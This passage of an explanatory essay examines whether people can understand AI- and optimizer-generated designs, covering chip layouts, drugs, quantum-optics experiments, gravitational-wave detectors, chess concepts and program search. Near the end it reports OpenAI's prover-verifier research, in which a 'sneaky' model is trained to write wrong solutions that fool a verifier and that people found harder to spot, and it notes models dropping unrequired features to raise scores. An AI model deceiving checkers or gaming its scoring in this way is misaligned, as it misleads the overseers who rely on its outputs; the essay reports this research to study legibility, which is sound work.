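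The project's speed is a weaker sign of what the models contributed. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, accepts that AI sped up the design but also credits heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, confirms in Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used* that the team was pragmatic and avoided difficult technologies such as stacking chips in three dimensions.

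People also kept the top level of the design easy to follow, partly to help the AI models that would later program the chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes the chip as a "clear, predictable programming target for both humans and AI", on which programs specify when data moves. Any obscure parts are inside arithmetic blocks whose inputs and outputs people can define exactly.

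### How the engineers checked it

Ho told Tom's Hardware that the team used the standard industry software for sign-off "because you want to make sure those results are good and correct", and that there is "no real alternative today". According to the article, tools from companies like Synopsys and Cadence run tests at this stage that include static timing analysis and signal integrity analysis. The final check on whether the layout met its limits was therefore done with standard tools, not with the models that proposed the changes.

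Sign-off does not cover the step where a model replaces one piece of RTL with another, so engineers need to compare the new code with the old. OpenAI's articles don't name the tools used for this comparison on Jalapeño, but they do for a later project with the chip company AMD. There the model rewrote blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor and used Synopsys tools to verify that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14 per cent in power, performance and area over heavily optimized versions. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture.

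A comparison like this lets engineers keep relying on what they know about the old code, even if nobody understands the new code. Suppose engineers wrote the old adder, read it, tested it for months and used it in an earlier chip. If the new adder gives the same output for every input, their reasons for trusting the old one's answers apply to the new one too. The new adder also repeats any errors in the old one's output, because the rewrite has to preserve that output.

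OpenAI says that its savings in Jalapeño were "silicon proven" when the first chips came back and the team got them running. Running chips are good evidence that the circuits work at speed, but much weaker evidence about rare arithmetic errors. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. A multiplier for two 4-bit numbers has only 256, so engineers can try them all, as Hodjat's team did with the evolved multiplexer rules.

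Tom's Hardware reports that a revised version of the Jalapeño chip delivers up to 25 per cent more performance per watt than the first working chips. It takes this as a hint that the new team overlooked something the first time, but adds that outsiders cannot tell whether people or AI were responsible.

### Did OpenAI's engineers understand the changes?

According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the company's podcast in 2025 that the models quickly found optimizations that would have taken human designers weeks. He said the company's experts recognized them as ideas already on their own lists. If so, the experts could explain the changes and had not reached them yet. But this is Brockman's summary of what his staff told him, and people can find an idea familiar once they have seen it, even if they were not about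 to propose it.

According to a French website, Ho said in 2026 that the engineers did not always understand the changes. The Tom's Hardware article on its interview with him does not include this remark. The claim can't be relied on without his exact words, because he could have meant anything from a puzzling line of code to a circuit that nobody could explain after weeks of study.

Both accounts could be accurate. Brockman was speaking in 2025, and OpenAI's first chip-design work that year used GPT-o3 mini, an early reasoning model. The models used at the end of the project were far more capable and worked directly on lower-level code, so their changes may have been harder to recognize.

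Engineers can accept a rewritten circuit without understanding it, because equivalence checking proves that it behaves like the original. Understanding matters more when someone has to modify the circuit. Suppose the next chip needs a new number format. The adder must then behave differently, so a proof that it matches the old one no longer shows that it is correct. An engineer who understands the circuit can adapt it, while one who doesn't can ask a model for a new circuit but needs a trustworthy description of the new behaviour to check it against. OpenAI already has a second generation of the chip well into development.

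### Processors designed from written requirements

OpenAI has also tested its models on tasks where they did not have to preserve a human-written circuit. The tasks used two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, a model received the existing code and had to make the processor faster. In the other, it received written requirements and templates showing how the processor connects to the rest of the system, and chose the internal organization itself.

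The score was the estimated number of instructions executed per second, which is instructions per clock cycle multiplied by clock frequency. A design that completes more instructions per cycle can still score lower if its clock is slower. For example, a processor that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 100 megahertz executes 50 million a second, while one that completes 0.6 at 80 megahertz executes only 48 million. The evaluator ran programs that the models had not seen. It gave zero to any design that failed a correctness check in simulation or used more than 16 times the original's area.

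At a comparable budget, all five models scored higher when they worked from written requirements than when they improved the existing design. OpenAI suggests this may be because the models could leave out features of the original processors, such as additional instructions and *performance counters*, circuits that record events so that engineers can see why a program runs slowly. These features do little for speed on the test programs, so the models had no scoring incentive to keep them.

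A missing thickness limit had a similar effect in Martins and Ning's example, but a missing counter is much harder to notice than a negative weight. Comparing a rewritten adder with the old one will reveal any change in its outputs. A processor with a new internal organization differs from the old one almost everywhere, so it has to be compared with the requirements, and a feature that nobody wrote down can disappear without failing a check. OpenAI itself says the test would be more like real chip design if it required those features, limited the area more tightly and checked timing after the physical layout.

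## What do chemists know about a molecule that a model generated?

Engineers can compare a redesigned processor with its written requirements, even if those are incomplete. Nobody could write complete requirements for a drug, because nobody has a full description of the body it has to work in. The active ingredient of a typical tablet is simple by comparison, a molecule of a few dozen atoms. Chemists can draw it on one page, confirm its structure with laboratory instruments, and identify the parts that attract water or might bond to a protein. But they can't tell from the drawing what the molecule will do to a patient. The liver may alter it, and it may bind to proteins other than its target.

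This is almost the reverse of the jet engine bracket, where simulation predicts stiffness well but engineers struggle to explain individual ribs. Chemists can often explain why a molecule has a particular group of atoms, but they need years of experiments to find out whether the molecule helps patients.

### Drugs that nobody could explain

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's *target*, the molecule it binds to, from its *mechanism of action*, the biological interaction that produces its effect. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a company to know the mechanism if the drug is safe and has some effect. It is still unclear how metformin, a common diabetes drug, works.

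At least half of all drugs date from a time when researchers tested them on whole tissues and rarely on isolated proteins. Even more recently, 37 per cent of the first drugs of their kind came from *phenotypic screens*, in which researchers look for a useful effect in cells or animals without choosing a target first. Like an optimizer's evaluator, such a screen measures the overall result without showing what caused it.

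Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, cite earlier estimates that 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known target and up to 18 per cent lack a well-defined mechanism. They then checked how many drugs really lack a known target. Of 1,382 approved drugs in a public database, 127 had no main target listed. The team set aside 49, mostly because they act on the skin, don't act through a protein or are used only for diagnosis. For the other 78, software compared each drug with the molecules known to bind each of more than 2,500 targets.

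Most of the targets missing from the database were already in the scientific literature. After the search and an update to the database, only 13 drugs, about 1 per cent of the total, still lacked a target.

A listed target can also be wrong. The database gave two families of receptors as the targets of benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, but the team found no direct evidence for this in the literature, and the drug barely affected either family in their tests. For the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine, none of the known targets explained why it relaxes muscles. The team found that it binds strongly to muscarinic receptors, which are accepted targets for this purpose. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

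occupied share = C/(C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. For one muscarinic receptor K is about 6.3 nanomolar, and the drug reaches 16 to 31 nanomolar in the blood, so it could occupy 72 to 83 per cent of them. This assumes that all of the drug in the blood is free to bind. The result makes the target plausible, but it doesn't prove that the drug relaxes muscles this way.

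According to a newer count in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, 49 of the 583 novel drugs (about 8 per cent) that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 had unclear mechanisms. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1 per cent above, because a drug can have a known target and still have an unclear mechanism.

### How a model proposes a molecule

Chemists estimate that there are up to 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, so they can make only a tiny fraction. *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics* describes searching this space with a *chemical language model*, which learns patterns in molecules written as strings of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, and generates new strings. *Accelerating antibiotic discovery through artificial intelligence* explains another method, the *variational autoencoder*, which learns to compress a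 molecule into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. Changing the numbers slightly before rebuilding gives a new molecule.

Neither method alone selects for a medical effect, so developers usually add other models that score the candidates for properties such as binding strength or toxicity, and search for candidates that score well. The search can drift towards candidates that the scoring models overrate, as it can with the surrogate models for radio chips.

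Chemists then ask whether the molecule can be made at all. If a synthesis takes ten steps and each step keeps 80 per cent of the material, only 11 per cent is left at the end. They also consider whether the molecule would survive on a shelf and in the stomach, and whether it resembles molecules that have failed before. Some groups of atoms often turn out to be toxic, and others react with laboratory tests and produce false results. A common measure of resemblance lists the small structural features of each molecule and computes

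similarity = c/(a + b − c)

where a and b are the numbers of features in the two molecules and c is the number they share. Two molecules with 40 and 50 features, 30 of them shared, have a similarity of 0.5. This kind of check is least informative for a molecule unlike any that chemists have tried, which is often what they want from a generative model.

Developers can make a generated molecule easier to understand by restricting the search. In an early demonstration, a model proposed molecules to block a protein called DDR1. Chemists made a few of these molecules, which worked in cells. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, reports the criticism that the project relied heavily on what chemists already knew about the features such a molecule needs. That reliance weakens the claim of discovery, but it also means chemists could recognize the designs, as antenna engineers could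 with the evolved Yagi.

### Two searches for antibiotics

*Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* describes how Krishnan and colleagues (2025, *Cell*) used a neural network to score more than 45 million existing compounds. They also generated over 36 million new molecules with a variational autoencoder and an evolutionary algorithm. After filtering out candidates that might harm human cells, chemists made and tested 24, about one in every 1.5 million generated. Seven of these acted selectively against bacteria. One lead compound, NG1, killed drug-resistant gonorrhoea bacteria in the laboratory and reduced the infection in mice.

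The team's experiments suggested that the lead compounds disrupt the bacteria's membranes and metabolism in ways that approved antibiotics do not. The researchers worked out this partial explanation after they had the molecules. Nobody knows how many of the millions of candidates that were never made would have worked, so the experiment gives little evidence of how good the models' scores were in general.

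Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Nature*, used neural networks to screen molecules rather than generate them, and wanted to know why a model favoured a molecule before they relied on its choice. According to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, they measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on bacteria and human cells, trained the networks on the results and predicted the effects of 12,076,365 others. They then traced the high scores to *substructures*, or groups of atoms within the molecules. Roughly, software removes pieces from a high-scoring molecule to find a small fragment that still scores highly.

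Chemists can test such an explanation by making new molecules that keep the fragment and change the rest. The substructures led Wong's team to a new class of antibiotics that, according to *The role of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, worked against *Staphylococcus aureus* in laboratory dishes and in animals. The fragment explains the model's prediction but not how the drug kills the bacteria, which biologists have to study in separate experiments.

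### Rentosertib

The AI-generated drug furthest along in development is rentosertib, a treatment from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. AI also proposed the drug's target, a protein called TNIK that researchers had mainly studied in connection with cancer.

Insilico's target-finding software learned from patients' genetic and other biological data and from scientific publications. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes how the researchers then narrowed the candidates to proteins that small molecules could probably block and that were new enough to patent. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing a molecule, then tested it in a safety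 trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

Chemists can explain the molecule's main features. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how the AI system generated molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with a particular point in TNIK's binding site. A water-repelling part of the molecule fills a deep pocket nearby. Chemists could not tell from the structure whether blocking TNIK would help patients. The protein is involved in several other signalling pathways, which makes side effects hard to predict.

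Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes a trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Patients received a placebo or one of three doses, assigned at random, for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main measure of effect was *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

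The difference is encouraging, but the groups were small. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts it at 119 millilitres, with a range from about −10 to 250, so these figures alone don't rule out that the drug has no effect. The measurement is also noisy. For two patients, readings taken before treatment differed by more than 600 millilitres. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the side effects for each group:

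| Group | Patients | Share with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

Insilico describes the rate of serious events as low in every group, but the group with the best lung function also had the most of them. Some may have been unrelated to the drug. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

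The trial also gave some evidence about the mechanism. In patients' blood, a protein linked to scar tissue decreased and an anti-inflammatory protein increased, and both changes correlated with better lung function. This fits the idea that blocking TNIK reduces scarring, although a correlation in a few dozen people can't confirm it.

A larger trial is now under way. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that the trial will run at 47 centres in China and measure how fast patients' lung capacity declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial began, if all goes well.

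### What the FDA asks about AI

The FDA judges a drug by evidence of its safety, effectiveness and quality, so it does not need an explanation of how a person or program arrived at the molecule. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), likewise covers AI that produces evidence for the regulator, for example by predicting side effects or replacing some animal studies. It excludes AI used in drug discovery.

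For those uses, the draft proposes seven steps for showing that a model's output is credible. A company needs more evidence when a decision relies more on the model and when a wrong decision would be worse. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's prediction alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose. The FDA rates this as high risk because a wrong prediction could leave someone without treatment. Under the draft, the company would have to justify the model used to decide who goes home but not the model used to design the drug.

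This is reasonable as long as the trials are an independent check. If a company also used AI to decide which harms to look for, a gap in the training data could affect both the design and the tests. The draft would cover using AI to choose which harms to look for if that affected the evidence on safety.

The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The agency received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and the draft's publication.

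### Could other designs go through clinical trials?

Clinical trials are the most developed way of reviewing a design by testing it. Researchers test a drug on cells and animals, then on a few healthy people, then on a few dozen patients, then on hundreds. At each stage they can stop before many people are harmed. Reviewers can reject a bad drug without understanding it, and many candidates fail. In 2025, AJMC reported that drugs discovered with AI had generally failed in mid-stage trials about as often as others.

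The method depends on every properly made tablet containing the same molecule, so that a result from one batch carries over to the next. Many engineered designs lack this consistency, and a test on one 3D-printed bracket is weaker evidence about the next. Patients, however, differ far more than jet engines do, so researchers need a placebo group to tell whether the drug made any difference. Their answer is an average, which can hide people the drug did not help.

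Researchers also have to choose what to measure. Patients with pulmonary fibrosis want to live longer and breathe more easily. Lung capacity is only a stand-in for those goals, so a drug can do well on that measure and still disappoint patients. In the rentosertib trial, the results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

Trials are also slow and expensive. Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* puts conventional drug development at more than 10 years and over $2 billion. The company sells a faster way to discover drugs, so it has a reason to give high figures, but its own drug still needs years of trials. Spending that much makes sense for a medicine that millions of people may take, but little sense for a bracket that flies on one spacecraft. Nobody could build a few hundred copies of a fusion machine to see how many work.

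Even a large trial includes only some of the people who will take a drug. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will almost certainly not appear among 320, so doctors and companies have to keep looking for harm after approval. Under the FDA draft, companies remain responsible for this monitoring whatever technology they use. Doctors can correct a mistake at this stage because patients can stop taking a drug, whereas engineers can't easily take a part out of a satellite. In the rentosertib trial, the adverse events cleared up when patients stopped taking the drug.

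Test results also apply only to the conditions tested. In April 2026, China's regulator cleared an inhaled version of rentosertib for human trials. Healthy volunteers and patients had already taken the same molecule orally in earlier trials, but the inhaled version will still start with a new safety study of about 80 people, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026).

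## Can machine designs be made understandable, and at what cost?

People can study a finished machine-made design to work out why it performs well, much as pharmacologists identified the targets of some drugs long after doctors had begun to prescribe them. They can also limit the search in advance to designs in a form they know how to interpret. Physicists who experiment with single photons have tried both approaches.

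### An idea from a puzzling printout

In late 2013 Mario Krenn, a physicist in Vienna, and his colleagues wanted to put three photons into a particular *entangled* state. Entangled photons share a single quantum state, so measuring one determines what the others will show. Each photon could take the value 0, 1 or 2, and all three had to match. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* reports that the team spent weeks designing experiments on blackboards without success. Krenn then wrote MELVIN, a program that combined lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other standard parts at random and calculated what each arrangement would produce. It found a working arrangement within hours.

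In early 2016, a later version of MELVIN produced a result that made no sense to Krenn. He had given it two crystals, each of which emits a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. He expected combining them to give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but MELVIN found an arrangement that gave far more. He suspected a bug, as Feldt had when his aircraft-braking programs scored too well.

After much effort, Krenn recognized a technique from the early 1990s. If the photons from two crystals travel along the same paths, nobody can tell from a detector click which crystal emitted the photon, and the two possibilities interfere. The rate of pairs depends on the square of the summed contributions. Two crystals that each emit 1,000 pairs a second can therefore yield 4,000 a second when their contributions are in step, since (1 + 1)² = 4, or none when they are opposed, since (1 − 1)² = 0. In MELVIN's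 arrangement, the crystals sat inside an interferometer, a device that splits a light path and recombines it, which made two crystals equivalent to a larger number with overlapping paths.

Once Krenn's team understood this, they could generalize it. With four crystals and four detectors, for example, interference should make either all four detectors click or none of them. Lan-Tian Feng's team at the University of Science and Technology of China worked with Krenn to build that experiment on a single photonic chip and collected data for more than 16 hours. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) credits the MELVIN approach with about a dozen new laboratory experiments.

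It is hard to say how much of the idea came from the program. Aephraim Steinberg, an experimentalist in Toronto, told Scientific American that, as far as he knew, no human had thought of the generalization in the intervening decades, and perhaps none ever would have. Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University said in the same article that such programs are still far from having truly new ideas. Steinberg agreed, calling them "just amazing tools" for now. Their view fits the history, since MELVIN produced one strange arrangement and people worked out the general principle. They were lucky that the arrangement resembled something already in the literature.

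### Removing parts until people can read the design

Physicists took weeks or months to explain MELVIN's designs. Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*, attribute this to the form of the designs, which were long sequences of optical parts assembled at random and never tidied up. Their next program, Theseus, instead describes an experiment as a graph. Each point is a path a photon can take, and each line between two points is a pair of photons that a source may emit into those paths. A line's colour gives the photons' values, and its weight gives the strength of the contribution.

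The program starts with every possible line. For six photons with three possible values each, there are 15 pairs of points and 9 colour combinations, or 135 lines. It then adjusts the weights ω to minimize

L(ω) = (1 − F(ω)) + α|ω|₁

where F measures how close the result is to the wanted state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and |ω|₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The second term favours designs with small weights. Theseus removes one line, optimizes again and repeats this as long as F stays above 0.95. The graph that remains is small enough for a physicist to study line by line.

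Graph theory had shown that sources of this kind cannot make six photons agree perfectly on three values without additional photons. Theseus found a way to come as close as anyone likes. In its graph the three wanted outcomes each have weight ω, and one unwanted outcome has weight ω³, so

F = 3ω²/(3ω² + ω⁶) = 1/(1 + ω⁴/3)

At ω = 0.5 this is 98.0 per cent and at ω = 0.3 it is 99.7 per cent, although the experiment then produces only 36 per cent as many useful events. The physicists saw that the design works by putting weak lines into the unwanted combination, and they extended the idea to more photons and more values without running the program again. They cite the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand something when they can recognize its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. This standard is stricter than being able to plausibly explain the design.

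The speed of the search also helped, because the program has to optimize again after every removal. Of 81 known states, Theseus found 76 within two hours, while an earlier MELVIN-type search had found 51 in 150 processor-hours. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) presents a successor to Theseus that uses the same kind of graph.

### Fifty detectors and three explanations

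Krenn later applied a similar method to a much larger instrument. LIGO detects gravitational waves, ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes, by comparing laser light that has travelled along two arms four kilometres long. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023 preprint; the work appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025) uses a template made of a grid of beam splitters and mirrors. The smallest version has up to 187 adjustable numbers. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so an optimizer that only adjusts these numbers can still change the layout.

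After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the search found at least 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, even after the team tuned Voyager's settings for each purpose. The preprint gives the total as 50 in some places and 59 in others. Software then simplified the designs by making each mirror as transparent or as reflective as possible and keeping the change if sensitivity barely suffered. The physicists then replaced complicated parts with simpler equivalents by hand and optimized the result again.

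They explain three simplified designs in detail. The one for supernovae sends the signal through a 17-metre cavity between mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. Light pressure moves these mirrors, and the team concluded that this movement amplifies the signal. To test this, they made the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation, so that light could not move them. The signal was about a thousand times stronger when the mirrors could move, while the noise was only slightly higher.

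The design for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was the least intuitive of the three, and simplifying it halved its sensitivity. A detector with half the sensitivity can observe mergers only half as far away, so it covers an eighth of the volume. Krenn and colleagues estimate that the original design improves on the tuned Voyager by an average factor of 4.1, which would mean observing about 69 times as many mergers. Half that improvement would mean about 9 times as many, so the simplified design would still be far better than Voyager. Some simplification was necessary anyway, because the full grid is too complex to build.

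Most of the designs have no such explanation. Krenn's institute, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, says in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* that many of the tricks in the designs are "still completely alien" to the researchers. They have published the whole collection as a "Detector Zoo" so that others can study it.

### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's moves

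AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether strong players could learn something new from it (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They looked for *concepts*, each represented as a direction in the network's internal numbers that goes with a particular kind of plan. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples.

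Four grandmasters then took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw the same puzzles with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

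| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, though the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. Each player was tested on different puzzles before and after, so easier puzzles or practice could account for part of the improvement. Players might also have learned that AlphaZero's answer is usually the surprising one.

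In one successful case, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The advanced pawn was a weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the move clever after seeing the continuation, and solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. The teaching failed for another concept, playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards.

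The players saw examples but no stated rule, so the study mainly measured whether they could predict AlphaZero's moves. Similarly, an engineer who had seen enough optimized brackets could guess where the next one would have ribs. That would help a reviewer, but the reviewer still would not know what a particular rib does.

### Searching for programs instead of answers

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Nature* in 2024, and its successor AlphaEvolve search for computer programs that solve a problem. Both produce code, which people have long experience of reading. AlphaEvolve proposed the change to Google's TPU circuit. Its users typically supply the evaluator themselves, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

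Google used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for its cluster scheduler, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines. Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, explain that Google preferred this rule to a neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

An example shows the advantage of a rule that people can understand. Suppose a scheduler sends each job to the machine whose free shares of processor and memory will be closest to each other afterwards. A job needs 4 cores and 4 gigabytes, and two machines each have 16 cores and 64 gigabytes. The first has 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so the job would leave 25 per cent of its cores and 19 per cent of its memory free. The second has 8 cores and 48 gigabytes free, so the job would leave 25 and 69 per cent free. The rule picks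 the first machine. An engineer can see why, and can also see that the rule ignores how long a job will run.

However, a design is not understandable just because it is written as code. The program that drew the ST5-3-10 antenna consisted of simple commands, but nobody could have worked out the antenna's logic by reading them. People also have to understand what they are asking for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions.

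### One program for a whole family of designs

A program can be more informative if it has to solve many cases. In *meta-design*, the search looks for a program that generates a design for every member of a family, rather than for a single design. *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024) applies this to the photon experiments. One of its families starts with this state of four photons, where x and y are the two possible values:

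xxxy + xxyx + yyxy + yyyx

The six-photon version has six terms, beginning with xxxxxy, and the eight-photon version has eight. In each term, the photons in the first half all have the same value, and the second half has exactly one y, with the rest x. For four photons, a table of separate designs might work without anyone seeing the pattern. A short program that also works for six and eight has to contain something general about how to build the experiment, and a physicist can look for it in the code.

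The table of results shows three correct states for this family and no previously known solution. For some other families it shows only two, so a program may fit the small cases without following the general rule. People can test for this by running the program on a larger case than the search used.

### Charging for connections

Researchers can also make a design easier to read by adding a penalty for complexity to the score. Theseus does this with the term α|ω|₁. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), Clune, Mouret and Lipson used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that had to recognize objects on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. In some runs the score depended only on performance, and in others it also penalized connections.

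Penalizing connection length produced networks that had more separate modules and performed better. The result held when the researchers penalized the number of connections instead, and when they scrambled the positions of the inputs. According to *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), the modular networks also adapted faster when the task changed from finding an object on either side to finding one on both sides, or the reverse. They took 12 generations, compared with 222 for networks evolved for performance alone.

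Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that networks without a penalty on connections did not develop a hierarchy even when the task had one. With the penalty, they developed both modules and hierarchy, performed better and adapted faster. These results support the earlier point that a search does not tend to produce modules unless people add a pressure towards them, which in this case was simple. However, the networks were small, and the researchers measured modularity rather than whether people could explain the networks. Another research group found that a penalty on connections also made optimized chip architectures more modular.

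### When readability costs performance

Restricting a search to readable designs cannot improve the best possible result, because those designs are a subset of all designs. But real searches rarely find the best possible design, and a restriction can help them by removing poor regions or making improvements easier to find. This is probably why the networks with a penalty on connections performed better. Theseus also found a type of quantum logic gate that needs fewer resources than a design from a MELVIN-type search. It took about one second, while the MELVIN-type search had taken 150,000 processor-hours. Requiring readability is more likely to worsen the result when the unrestricted search already works well.

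In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a language model only to reach correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as the training progressed. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

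The team then trained for *legibility*, which means that a checker can tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge solutions. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it had to write wrong ones that did. If V is the verifier's score for a solution, relative to the average for that problem, the reward was

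R = +V if V > 0 and the solution fits the role
R = −V if V > 0 and it does not
R = −1 if V ≤ 0

A correct solution with V = 0.8 therefore earned 0.8 in the helpful role and −0.8 in the sneaky role. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the process repeated.

After several rounds, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the original model's, and the helpful solutions were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. A verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train it, worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

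The legibility tax may be smaller than the experiment suggests. The model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the two. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* does this by training one model only for correct answers, then training a "translator" model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. The original experiment also used a single set of easy problems, and a judgment made in 45 seconds is a narrow measure of human understanding.

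A reader who checks every step of a written mathematics solution has checked the answer, however the model arrived at it. But a written explanation of a bracket is separate from the bracket, so it can be wrong even if it is clear and consistent. The scheduler rule is closer to the mathematics, because engineers read the same code that runs.

### Explanations that convince without being true

The OpenAI experiments show how easily training can make answers convincing without making them correct. In another version, the team rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier and ended each round when fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct. The verifiers became harder to fool over several rounds, but in a pilot study the contractors did not become noticeably better at judging the solutions. In a separate pilot, wrong solutions from the sneaky role became harder for people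 to spot as training went on. The team says both pilots had design flaws, so these results are only suggestive.

People can also mislead themselves without any such training. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari attribute the improvement in their broadband detector to a three-kilometre cavity that filters the light leaving the arms, so that light pressure on the mirrors helps reduce noise. The project page *Generative Optical Design*, from the Caltech group that includes Adhikari, attributes it to an internal recycling arrangement that cancels an effect of the arms and widens the frequency range. The page may describe the same physics in other terms or refer to another of the seven broadband designs. Both explanations sound reasonable, and someone who read only one would have little reason to doubt it.

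An explanation becomes testable when it predicts what a change will do. Suppose an engineer says one rib of the jet engine bracket is there to resist twisting. Without the rib, the bracket should then twist noticeably more, but its sag under the vertical load should hardly change. If the rib is a leftover with no function, neither measurement should change much. The engineer can write down both predictions, then measure one bracket with the rib and one without. The predictions have to come first because almost any result can seem to fit an explanation afterwards.

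Several of the studies above did something similar. Schut and colleagues tested their method on chess themes that people had already labelled. They pushed AlphaZero's internal numbers in the direction of a theme, and the program then solved more puzzles on that theme. The gain was larger for directions that had identified the theme more accurately. Chemists can test the fragment behind an antibiotic prediction by making new molecules that contain it. Feng used a chip to test the overlapping-path idea with an arrangement that MELVIN had not produced.

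Making the detector's mirrors infinitely heavy was a weaker test, because the team ran it in the same simulator that had scored the designs, so it could show only why the design did well in the simulation. The simulator's users already knew that the scoring could mislead a search. When they scored detectors at fewer than 100 frequencies, the search produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies.

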